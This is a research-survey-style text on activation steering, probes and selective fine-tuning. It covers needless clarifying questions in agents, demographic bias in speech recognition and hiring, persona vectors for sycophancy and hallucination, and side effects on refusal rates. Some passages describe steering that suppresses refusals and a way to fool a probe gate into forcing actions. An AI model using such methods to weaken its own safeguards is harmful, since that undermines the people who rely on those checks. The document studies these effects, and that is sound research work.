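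A probe's direction may also be a poor match for whatever the model uses to represent ambiguity. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) argues that this objection makes little difference to similar experiments. On its account, there is a gap between belief and action, whatever the cause, if accurate information is easy to read from the activations and the model's actions don't make full use of it. This is a reasonable definition of the gap, but it doesn't justify the claim that the model decides without using its representation of ambiguity.

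Qwen's behavior without steering provides simpler evidence. It asked questions about roughly 93% of ambiguous requests and 84% of clear ones, so whatever it computes about ambiguity changed the rate of asking by only about nine points.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They gave four models access to a calculator or a search engine, and counted a tool as necessary for a question if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. On arithmetic, the models made the wrong choice about using the tool in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases. Probes could often predict both whether a tool was needed and whether the model would use it. In most of the errors traced in two models, the probe's prediction of whether the tool was needed was correct, but the model did the opposite.

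The word "knowing" in the paper's title may be too strong. The probe was trained on labels of the model's successes and failures, and Cheng and colleagues note that an arithmetic problem's difficulty is visible in the expression itself. A probe could therefore do well by detecting long calculations. The signal was weaker on factual questions, where difficulty is less visible.

Without editing activations, their correction forced the token that begins a tool call when the probe predicted that a tool was necessary, and blocked that token otherwise. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced wrong choices from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. A good detector and a simple rule can therefore be enough when the behavior depends on a single token.

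### Gated steering on Qwen

Zavattari and colleagues combined their two probes into a gate that triggers steering only if the belief probe classifies the request as clear and the behavior probe predicts that the agent will ask a question. The system then edits the activation only once, at the last token of the prompt. *GAPS* (2026) lists several other methods since CAST that use a probe to switch steering on or adjust its strength.

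They tested the gate on Qwen in three runs, each with 200 new requests.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures without steering | 91 | 86 | 95 |
| Failures with gated steering | 24 | 17 | 16 |
| Reduction in failures | 74% | 80% | 83% |
| Ambiguous requests acted on, before and after steering | 8, 11 | 6, 8 | 5, 9 |
| Interventions without steering | 67 | 65 | 72 |
| Interventions with gated steering | 9 | 0 | 2 |
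| Interventions with an instruction instead | 80 | 66 | 82 |

The model lost only two to four of its roughly 93 legitimate questions per run. The simulated burden fell by 73%, 91% and 87%, though the first figure ranged from 45% to 95% depending on which episodes the supervisor watched. In a blind check of 60 episodes, the independent annotator found 81% fewer interventions with steering, close to the rule's 87%.

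The burden formula treats all interventions alike, but acting on an ambiguous request is usually worse than asking an unnecessary question, because an action such as sending the wrong draft may do irreversible harm. Across the three runs, steering added 9 actions on ambiguous requests and reduced other failures, mostly needless questions, from 253 to 29. That is about 25 fewer failures for each added action. If one such action is worse than 25 needless questions, the steering does more harm than good.

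The ratio also depends on how common needless questions are. If Qwen had asked only a tenth as many and the gate had worked equally well, steering would have removed about 22 failures and still added 9 wrongful actions.

*VERS* shows how much the rarity of a gate's target matters, because its gate did no better than random skipping. The gate was meant to suspend steering before useful self-checks, which turn a wrong answer into a right one. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.84, but only about 0.5% of the model's paragraph breaks came just before a useful check. The gate fired at 10% of breaks and caught 37% of the useful checks, so in 10,000 breaks it would fire 1,000 times and catch about 19 of the 51 useful checks. Targets were far more common in the tests of needless questions, where the gate had one in about 42% of episodes.

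Zavattari and colleagues tested for damage to other abilities with only 12 unrelated questions per run, and the score did not change. Even if none of the 12 answers changed, the edit could still affect up to about a fifth of answers to similar questions. The gate fired on 2 of the 36 questions across the three runs. They describe this as "essentially never", but the true rate could be well above 10%.

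The belief probe was also trained only on one-line requests about three items, and there is no evidence that it would detect ambiguity in a real inbox or codebase. Zavattari and colleagues warn that someone who caused the probe to misclassify an ambiguous request could make the gate force an action on it.

### Weak rivals to steering

Adding "do not ask unnecessary questions" to the prompt increased the number of interventions in all three runs, though by only one in the second. Zavattari and colleagues call this their cleanest argument that editing activations is more than a complicated way of giving an instruction. But they tested only one instruction on one model with 3 billion parameters. Prompting beat most steering methods in AxBench, and a better instruction or a few worked examples might have helped.

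A stronger baseline would have been to block the token that begins a question whenever the gate fires, as Cheng and colleagues did for tool calls. In this test, the first token of the reply determines whether the agent asks or acts. If blocking that token worked as well as steering, the gate would account for the whole benefit and the located direction would be unnecessary.

The experiments on Gemma support this suspicion. Zavattari and colleagues compared the behavior direction with a "style" direction, which they built by telling the model either always or never to ask and taking the difference between the average activations under the two instructions. With the milder edit on Gemma, the style direction flipped all 76 needless questions, while the behavior direction flipped 9. With the gate in place, the style direction reduced the burden by 89% and the behavior direction by 63%. On Qwen,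 the style direction had little effect.

They therefore revised their claim to say that the gate makes the correction selective and that the best direction to steer along depends on the model. This helps developers, who can use any direction that works. But it weakens the case for the earlier localization on Gemma, because another direction, not derived from the failures, controlled the decision better.

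Zavattari and colleagues also used an SAE to check whether finer features could separate the decision from the style. Ten of its 16,000 or so features predicted the decision as well as the full probe. Of the 50 features most closely tied to each direction, 19 were shared, compared with the 0.15 expected by chance. On 78 needless questions, changing the features tied only to the behavior flipped none, and neither did changing those tied only to the style. Changing the shared features flipped 4, and changing the ten best predictors flipped 7. The ineffective features had labels such as "user choices" and "unclear or undetermined", which made them seem like the right ones to edit. The counts are low partly because the researchers used only the milder edit.

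### Training the correction into the weights

Gated steering requires extra code whenever the model runs, so Zavattari and colleagues also tried to train the correction into the weights with LoRA. In one version they trained only a band of layers around the located layer (layers 24 to 31 on Qwen), and in the other they trained all layers. Both versions used the overseer's corrections and examples of the model's own good replies as training data.

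A trained model passed if it needed at most half as many interventions, reduced the burden by at least 50%, lost no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions, and lost no more than 5 points on a 50-item test of general ability. The table counts the runs that passed.

| Model | Located layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 (lost 14, 11 and 12 legitimate questions) |
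| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 1 (never asked at all) | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 (lost 15, 12 and 12) | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 (lost 51, 92 and 81) | 2 of 3 (lost 15 in the other) |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Training the located layers passed in 4 of 13 runs, and training all layers passed in 9. Without other information, training all layers is the safer choice.

Some of these verdicts are much firmer than others. On Gemma and Mistral-Nemo, localized training removed most or all of the useful questions. But the deciding losses on Qwen and OLMo were close to the limit of 10, and chance could shift such counts by several questions. When Zavattari and colleagues retrained the localized Qwen model from a different starting point, one version lost exactly 10. The case for localized training on Qwen is stronger because training all layers also created a new fault. In 9 to 15 of 100 episodes,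 the model repeated a question the user had already answered.

The burden formula partly explains Phi-4's failures. In the first run, localized training cut total failures from 28 to 10, but the burden fell only 28%, from 0.405 to 0.290. Most of Phi-4's burden came from watching, which continues even when the agent makes few mistakes. In the third run, the burden was 0.12 even though the supervisor never had to intervene.

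Rerunning the unedited models was also important. On OLMo, a bug had added stray text to the end of replies, which made the original model look worse than it was and the edits look better. Zavattari and colleagues found the bug by checking whether the unedited model behaved as it had when they first collected the data.

### Does the choice of layers matter?

In the Qwen comparison, the localized version trains particular layers and also fewer of them, so either difference could explain the result. Training an equally wide band of other layers would have separated the two explanations. Henry (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, ran this kind of control with the same Qwen model on scheduling problems. Training the eight most active of 36 layers gave 39.8% accuracy, compared with 40.7% for eight random layers. Activity is a weaker guide than the causal test that Zavattari and colleagues used,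 so their layers might still have beaten random ones.

Other studies have found benefits from training selected layers. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) switched off parts of each layer in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then trained only the 8 of its 28 layers where this had the largest effect. The resulting model reached 59.1% accuracy on commonsense questions, compared with 56.9% when all layers were trained. But this comparison, too, changes both which layers are trained and how many.

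In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) located the parameters that mattered for a task before training, trained mainly those, and compared the results with training a random selection. Arithmetic accuracy was 55.8% when they selected individual neurons and 43.8% with a random selection. On logic and language tasks, the two methods scored within about a point of each other. The researchers argue that a model's parts may play different roles once it has learned a new task, so the untrained model is a poor guide to which parameters to train. When they trained briefly on 1% of the data before locating the parameters, arithmetic accuracy rose to 87.2%, and extrapolating further along the direction of training raised it to 98.8%.

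That explanation fits needless questions less well, because the model already asks questions before training. But it still has to learn when not to ask, and this may require other layers. Zavattari and colleagues trained bands of layers of different widths in Gemma and found that three layers were too few to learn the corrections. With 8 to 12 layers, the model learned to stop asking altogether. It learned to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones only with 18 of its 26 layers. Qwen learned this with 8 of 36 layers.

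Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is a partial parallel. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) proposed finding the attention heads most responsible for it and training only those. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) repeated the method with 32 of a model's 576 heads. The sycophancy rate was 0.43 with these heads switched off, compared with 0.59 with 32 random heads switched off. This is evidence that the chosen heads contribute more to sycophancy than random ones, but it doesn't by itself show that they are the best ones to train.

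### Two rules that failed

Zavattari and colleagues hoped to predict which kind of training would work. After the first two models, they noticed that the behavior and style directions were nearly perpendicular on Qwen, with a cosine of 0.12, but overlapped on Gemma, with a cosine of 0.52. They wrote down a rule that localized training would succeed when the cosine was low. OLMo had a cosine of 0.07, so the rule predicted that localized training would pass and that training all layers would fail. Instead, localized training failed and training all layers passed.

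The most effective layer was about 80% of the way through Qwen and Gemma but near the middle of OLMo, so they wrote down a second rule, that perhaps localized training fails when too many later layers can undo it. Both rules correctly predicted failure on Mistral-Nemo. On Phi-4, the first rule predicted that localized training would pass everything, and the second that it would lose too many legitimate questions. It lost only 9, which was within the limit, but reduced the burden by too little, so both rules were wrong. Zavattari and colleagues did not fit a third rule to the same five models.

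The evidence against the first rule is good, because OLMo's results contradicted it in all three runs. The evidence against the second rule is weaker, because it comes from Phi-4's first run. In the second run, localized training lost 11 legitimate questions, as the second rule predicted, and in the third it passed everything, as the first rule predicted. A different order of runs could have led to a different conclusion. The second rule also relied on an early estimate that OLMo's best layer was 53% of the way through the model. A later procedure put it at 66%, where the rule makes no prediction.

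Zavattari and colleagues recorded these predictions only in their own notes. They do not call this preregistration, and they say readers must take their word for the timing. For two of the three models they added after Qwen and Gemma, they wrote the predictions minutes after training began, but before evaluating any trained model. The notes include two rules that failed, which is some evidence that the dates are real, because people who invent dates usually do so to support a success.

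### A fault outside the model

Zavattari and colleagues had planned to study a different failure. In 45% to 67% of episodes, three models asked a reasonable question, received an answer and then asked again. Before probing for the cause, the researchers checked the software around the model and found that the second prompt did not include the agent's first question. When they added it, the failure disappeared in both models they retested.

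Editing the weights might have hidden this fault, and could also have taught the agent never to ask a second question, even when it needed to. Zavattari and colleagues therefore recommend checking the surrounding software first, then trying a prompt, then gated steering, and editing the weights last. This order starts with the repairs that take the least effort and are easiest to reverse. The same failure returned later, when they trained all of Qwen's layers. The prompt by then included the first question, and the cause this time was in the weights.

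## Demographic bias in speech recognition and hiring

Fairness concerns differences between groups, so researchers have to check how an edit affects each group. Two studies tried to reduce such differences by changing how a model represents traits such as sex, age or race. In speech recognition, steering changed what probes detected but hardly reduced transcription errors. In hiring, neutralizing the model's representations of race and gender nearly eliminated the differences in interview rates. The studies' results may differ as much because they measured different outcomes as because they used different edits.

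### An early test on Claude 3 Sonnet

An early attempt, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed close to normal between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range.

Within that range, some features worked well. Raising the strength of one labeled "Multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% on a question-answering test. But raising one labeled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10%, and the feature also increased age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion affected answers about immigration more than the feature for immigration did (21.6% compared with 3.9%).

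These side effects all occurred inside the sweet spot, so stable exam scores did not show that the steering was harmless. The labels describe only when a feature is active and were poor predictors of these effects. In a small comparison on political questions, prompting was about as specific as steering.

### Steering speech recognition across groups

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, studied three speech recognizers: Whisper-medium, HuBERT-large and Wav2Vec2-large. They used up to 1,500 English test clips from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, and 428 from the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same passage. Their fairness measure was the gap between two groups' word error rates:

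$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{added words}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

HuBERT had an error rate of 12.0% for native Spanish speakers and 3.3% for native English speakers.

The speakers' traits were easy to decode. On Common Voice, the best probes for sex scored 0.92 to 0.94 on macro-F1 (which weights each group equally), compared with 0.50 for guessing. Accent probes scored 0.54 to 0.70 and age probes 0.35 to 0.40, compared with about 0.2 for guessing.

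Bourrel and colleagues then steered clips from the group with more errors toward the group with fewer. For the steering vector, they used either the difference in means or a probe's weights, and they added it at one layer throughout the clip. They did not steer the other group's clips, so any drop in the first group's error rate narrowed the gap by the same amount. After searching many settings, they reran 22 of them. The table shows four of these, with the share of steered clips that a probe at the next layer assigned to the target group.

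| Recognizer and direction | Clips | Assigned to target group, before and after | Error gap before (points) | Change in steered group's error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, male to female | 779 | 5.5%, 99.9% | 0.76 | −0.24 |
| HuBERT, teens to forties | 263 | 17.9%, 98.5% | 9.87 | −0.44 |
| HuBERT, Spanish to English | 36 | 2.8%, 47.2% | 8.66 | −0.68 |
| Wav2Vec2, male to female | 779 | 8.1%, 99.9% | 3.55 | +0.12 |

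In nine of the 22 reruns, the 95% confidence interval for the change in errors was entirely below zero. The largest improvement closed only about 8% of its gap and came from 36 recordings. The Whisper result closed nearly a third of its gap, but that gap was initially under one point.

Even these gains may be overstated. Bourrel and colleagues chose the 22 settings after seeing the results of their search and had no fresh test set to confirm the gains. They also did not steer along random directions for comparison, so the gains may have nothing to do with the speakers' groups.

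### Why a probe can move without the errors changing

The Wav2Vec2 result shows why a change in a probe's score is a misleading measure of success. The steering vector came from the probe's weights, and a push in that direction raises the score more than an equally long push in any other direction. If the weights are $w$, a push of length $\alpha$ along them raises the score by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert$. Suppose $\lVert w\rVert$ is 5 and the score starts at −2.4, which corresponds to a probability of 8%. A push of length 1 raises the score to 2.6 and the probability to 93%. If the activation has a length of 100, that push is only 1% of its length.

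Bourrel and colleagues measured the shift with a separate probe at the next layer, but most of the change from steering would still have been in the residual stream there. By the last layer, the shift had almost disappeared: the probe assigned 40.6% of clips to the female group with steering and 39.7% without. The small rise in errors could easily have been due to chance.

A lasting shift doesn't guarantee fewer errors either. In Whisper, the probe still assigned 96.5% of clips to the female group at the encoder's last layer, up from 5.1%, but the error rate fell by only 0.24 points. The largest improvement in the table came with the smallest probe shift. A probe shift can confirm that an edit reached the later layers, but finding out whether the edit reduced errors requires checking the transcripts.

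Bourrel and colleagues also tested whether probe accuracy could identify the best layer to steer. For sex in Whisper, the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and its best steering benefit was 0.004. The probe was most accurate at layer 9, while steering worked best at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering.

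Neither correlation is strong evidence about probes in general. Steering helped Whisper so little that the differences between layers could be mostly noise, and the correlation would then be near zero even if the probe were a good guide. For HuBERT, the reported p-value of 0.001 comes from shuffling the layers as if they were independent, but neighboring layers usually resemble each other, so two curves that both peak in the middle of a network can correlate strongly by chance.

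### Why anti-bias instructions failed in hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which applicants for IT jobs to interview. They gave each of 111 real resumes different names to signal race and gender, and measured the difference in interview rates. In simple tests, instructions not to discriminate kept this difference close to zero.

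Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, job locations and culture. With the same instructions, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and always favored Black over White candidates and women over men.

No single detail explains the failure. Three commercial models developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given Meta's company description and answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the diversity-related text from Meta's description made little difference. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have exposed the bias.

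The simple tests may also have hidden some bias because the models accepted nearly everyone. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test and 40% in the realistic one. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve and a favored name adds a small fixed amount, the same bonus changes about 1.8 times as many decisions at the 40% rate, because more candidates are close to the cutoff. This would widen a 2-point gap to about 3.6 points. The gap grew to 11 points, so most of the increase must have another cause, probably the added context.

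### Neutralizing race and gender

Karvonen and Marks found the race and gender directions using a separate set of artificial decision scenarios. At each layer, they took the difference in means between the two groups, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $u$. The neutral value is halfway between the two groups' average projections onto $u$.

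The edit sets the projection to this value with the formula Zavattari and colleagues used to stop needless questions, but here the edit applies to every candidate, at every token and layer. If the averages are 6 for White names and 2 for Black names, every projection becomes 4. Setting the projection to zero would move both groups well outside their usual range. In early trials, that simpler edit worked on two models but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

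The edit reduced racial and gender gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when Karvonen and Marks removed the names and signaled race through membership in a college alumni group, such as Emory's or that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. This is good evidence that the directions capture more than particular names, because the researchers had built them from other text.

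However, the edit may not remove all information about race. Suppose the group averages differ by 3 on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 3, and by 1 on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.3. Dividing by the standard deviations tilts $u$ toward the second coordinate, so neutralizing $u$ leaves about 80% of the original distance between the averages. A new probe might still detect race, even if the interview decisions no longer depend on it. Karvonen and Marks aimed only to neutralize race's effect on decisions.

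### Effects on ability and acceptance rates

Karvonen and Marks used MMLU to check for lost ability. They also recorded how many candidates each model accepted.

| Model | MMLU accuracy, before and after | Acceptance rate in realistic test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
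| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Gemma-3 12B gave about 14% more wrong answers after the edit, so its loss is larger than it may look. Its acceptance rate also rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot explain the whole rise. If half of the candidates have favored names, raising the acceptance rate of the others to match increases the average by half the gap. Even if race and gender each had a gap of 12 points, closing both would raise the average by only 12 points. The edit must therefore have made the model more lenient in general, and an employer using it would interview a quarter more people.

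Another weakness is that the main results don't include a control edit along an unrelated direction. A random direction would be too easy to beat, as it was in the tests of needless questions. A better control would neutralize a real but irrelevant trait that separates the candidates equally well. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026), a study of erasing traits found in text profiles, included random removal as a control. In that study, removing more directions generally reduced disparities further, but removing 24 instead of 50 often gave a better balance between reducing disparities and preserving accuracy.

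### Later work on hiring and lending

Later work supports the finding about prompts but has not repeated the internal edit. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 resumes in a standard Japanese format. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and an instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. Removing the names almost eliminated the gap, although GPT-4o then refused to evaluate 42% of the resumes. Removing names is simpler than editing activations, but it would not help when a college or another detail reveals the trait.

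Other researchers have found group differences inside models whose decisions look fair. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) tested three smaller models on a modified version of the hiring task. Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender, but activations along a direction for expertise did differ between groups. Steering along this direction changed hiring rates, and in Llama-3-8B negative steering lowered the rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. Yet in that model, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. The scores therefore predicted the model's ordinary decisions poorly, even though steering could change those decisions.

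*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found a similar pattern in mortgage decisions. Gemma-3 12B approved 27.3% of applications with White-associated names and 27.1% of otherwise identical ones with Black-associated names. Adding a scaled-up version of the average difference between the groups' activations at certain middle layers could turn nearly all of 32 approvals for White-associated names into denials. But this took up to 40 times the natural difference, so it doesn't show that the natural difference affects decisions.

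They also built placebo vectors from pairs of names associated with the same race, and these changed far fewer decisions. But the placebo vectors were much shorter, and the steering formula does not correct for length. The comparison may therefore have the problem of unequal edit sizes that Eftekharizadeh described.

Tripathy and Buckmann also searched for prompts that would bring out racial bias without asking for it. The most effective of the four lowered approvals to 10.0% for applicants with Black-associated names, compared with 37.6% for those with White-associated names. The two prompts with the largest gaps both told the model to consider the applicant's name, while the two that didn't produced gaps of only 7.8 and 1.8 points. This supports Karvonen and Marks's finding that a model can pass a simple fairness test and fail under another prompt, but the result depends heavily on the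 prompt.

### Removing a trait or pushing along it

The two main studies changed the activations differently. Suppose two groups have average projections of 2 and 6. Adding 4 to everyone's projection gives 6 and 10, which leaves the gap unchanged. Adding 4 only to the lower group closes the gap, but it requires knowing who belongs to that group. Bourrel and colleagues used the speakers' true labels for this, which would not normally be available to a recognizer in real use. Karvonen and Marks instead used neutralizing, which in this example would set both projections to 4 and needs no labels once researchers have found the direction. They also repeated the edit at every layer, so later layers were less likely to undo it.

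Removal does not reliably work, though. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study in which Nguyen and Tan erased race information from two small models. This roughly halved the bias but carried over poorly to other prompts. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, deleted bias directions from ten models and tested the models' preference for stereotyped sentences. Deleting a direction at one layer reduced this preference in 35% of runs, and deleting it at the last five layers did so in 42.5%, about as often as an edit that changed the scores at random could.

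Chand and colleagues tried four methods, including prompting and weight editing. Across all four, a combined score for fairness and coherence improved significantly on the targeted bias in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly on other biases in 31.5%. Their deletion experiments test removal less well than the hiring study does, because the researchers took each direction from the last layer and applied it at earlier layers too. They also set projections to zero, the variant that damaged Gemma-3.

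Whether an edit closes a demographic gap may depend at least as much on the outcome measured as on the edit itself. The hiring study compared copies of the same resume, so any systematic gap had to come from the details that signaled race or gender, and an edit that hides those details from the rest of the model will close it. The speech study compared different people, whose recordings may also differ in sound quality or speaking speed. Changing how the recognizer represents a speaker's group does not make an unclear word clearer. A recognizer may even need information about accent to interpret a vowel correctly, whereas a hiring model has no legitimate need for an applicant's race.

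The hiring measure is also easier to satisfy than the speech measure. A model that rejects everyone has no gap in interview rates, so a smaller gap doesn't show that anyone received a better decision. In the speech study, an edit could succeed only by reducing errors for the group that had more of them.

For a direct comparison, researchers could neutralize speaker traits at every layer of a recognizer and measure the same error gaps. Bourrel and colleagues cite 2023 work that removed information about speakers' identity from a speech model but kept information about speech sounds, so the experiment looks feasible. If the gaps remained, the traits that probes detect would probably not be their main cause.

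## Side effects of steering on safety and other behaviors

When Karvonen and Marks neutralized race and gender in Gemma-3 12B's hiring decisions, the model also began to accept more applicants. Larger studies have found that many kinds of steering change the target behavior as intended but also cause unintended changes in other behaviors. These side effects are not always harmful. If steering a model toward using analogies also makes its explanations simpler, many users would welcome the change.

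### Persona vectors

Persona vectors are directions for character traits, such as sycophancy or hallucination (stating made-up facts). Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025, in work connected with Anthropic. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers write one instruction that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it, and the model answers the same questions under both. A second model scores every answer for the trait and for coherence, and only answers that pass on both are kept. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows the original method, uses five versions of each instruction, 20 questions and a pass mark of 50 out of 100. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two remaining sets of answers, averaged over their tokens.

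The recipe is easy to reuse because it needs little more than a description of the trait. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) started from a list of 240 traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied an adapted version to checkpoints from different points in OLMo-3-7B's training. Vectors from the first 0.22% of pretraining could already steer the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Quite different vectors can therefore produce the same trait, and their side effects may differ.

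A persona vector captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of answers, and the trait may be only part of that. For example, a model instructed not to make things up presumably admits ignorance or declines to answer more often. The difference in means for hallucination would then include a general push toward answering, which could also affect how the model treats requests it ought to refuse.

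### Preventing a trait during training

In preventative steering, researchers add a persona vector while they fine-tune the model and remove it when training ends. The more obvious method is to subtract the vector while the model runs.

Suppose the training data show hallucination at a level of 10 on some internal scale, and the model starts at 2. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model reaches 10. If the vector adds 8 during training, the model already matches the data, so training does not change the weights in this respect. When the researchers remove the vector, the model returns to 2. If the vector added only 5, training would change the weights to add the other 3, and the model would be at 5 after the vector was removed.

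Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested this on a task where training causes hallucination as a side effect. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Its accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also made up more answers to other questions. Subtracting the vector at run time brought hallucination back to its original level but reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering brought hallucination back to the same level with 79% accuracy and no loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It is clearly the better of the two methods, though it still lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 points.

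Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on medical data that contained no bad behavior. In the toy example, such data would show hallucination at a level of 2. If the vector adds 5, the weights must learn −5 to match the data, and the model ends at −3 once the vector is removed. Sycophancy and hallucination scores did fall in a similar way, from their ordinary levels to about zero. This overshoot looks harmless, but training should cancel anything else the vector adds in the same way, including a push toward answering dangerous requests. Chen and Arditi found almost no change in MMLU accuracy, and they limit their conclusion to what MMLU can measure.

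### An audit with safety benchmarks

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether the method also leaves refusals unchanged. They fine-tuned three models on data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination, adding the matching vector at one layer, at strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. After removing the vector, they measured the trait, coherence and MMLU accuracy. To test safety, they used HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which measure how readily a model helps with harmful requests, and the unsafe requests in XSTest.

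Without steering, fine-tuning raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the trait scores at the highest steering strength and the share of harmful HarmBench requests that the models complied with.

| Vector | Model | Trait score at strength 3 | Harmful requests answered, strength 0 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3%, 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0%, 22.0% |
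| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2%, 6.3% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20%, 14% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2%, 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48%, 48% |

The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusals came at strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still had hallucination scores above 96%. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, and coherence held steady or rose slightly, so a developer who checked only these two measures would have missed the change in refusals.

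This side effect seems good, since the models gave fewer harmful answers. They probably weren't just refusing everything, because they still made things up, and the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of the unsafe XSTest requests. But Tang and colleagues did not report how often the models refused harmless requests, which usually happens more when models are made to refuse more harmful ones.

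Without steering, the models complied with 61% to 91% of the HarmBench requests after training on the hallucination data, compared with 8% to 48% after training on the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues infer that the hallucination data had made the models refuse less often and that steering may mostly have counteracted this. That fits the account in which the vector carries a push toward answering, because if the vector supplies the push during fine-tuning, the weights don't have to change to produce it. The audit has no safety scores from before fine-tuning, so it can't show whether steering made the models safer than they were originally or only undid part of the damage.

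For sycophancy, the benchmarks gave conflicting results. On Llama, compliance rose on HarmBench but fell on XSTest, from 8.5% to about 6.5%. The HarmBench percentages are consistent with a set of 159 requests, which would mean harmful answers rose from 13 to 19. With only one training run at each strength, that could easily be chance. The result for Qwen2.5-14B is harder to dismiss as chance. HarmBench showed no change and StrongREJECT improved from 67% to 61%, but compliance with unsafe XSTest requests rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues describe the sycophancy shifts as small, but 17 points is a large loss, and someone who ran only HarmBench would have missed it.

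The audit is a weaker test of preventative steering itself. Chen and Arditi brought hallucination down to its original level by steering at every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered at only one layer and left most of the trait in place. Tang and colleagues also took the layers for Qwen2.5-14B from the smaller Qwen model, scaled by depth, instead of searching for good ones. Their results show that stable MMLU scores are poor evidence of stable safety, but not how refusals change when the method works as intended.

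### Harmful and beneficial changes

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for studying side effects more broadly, built from 18 datasets in nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, social behavior and moral judgment. The researchers applied five steering methods to three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tried to reduce two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias and, as a stress test, to suppress refusals.

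They score success by how much of the remaining room for improvement an edit closes, so a rise from 80% to 85% counts as 25%. For side effects, they take the typical size of the change on the $n$ datasets outside the target area:

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

If an edit changes three other scores by +3, −4 and 0 points, its entanglement is $\sqrt{(9+16+0)/3} \approx 2.9$. Unlike the specificity score of Barez and colleagues, entanglement doesn't shrink when the intended effect grows. But squaring removes the signs, so an improvement raises entanglement as much as an equal loss does.

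Siu and colleagues therefore also split the squared total into a harmful part and a beneficial part. In the example, the loss of 4 points contributes 16 of the 25, or 64%. Of 990 off-target changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were also larger and accounted for 84.3% of the squared total.

These figures are a rough guide, because they combine very different interventions and the counts include changes too small to distinguish from chance. Suppressing refusals, which is itself harmful, caused some of the largest losses, especially in social behaviors such as sycophancy, where 99% of the squared change was for the worse. But it also had some good side effects on tests of honesty and factual accuracy, where only 30% of the squared change was harmful.

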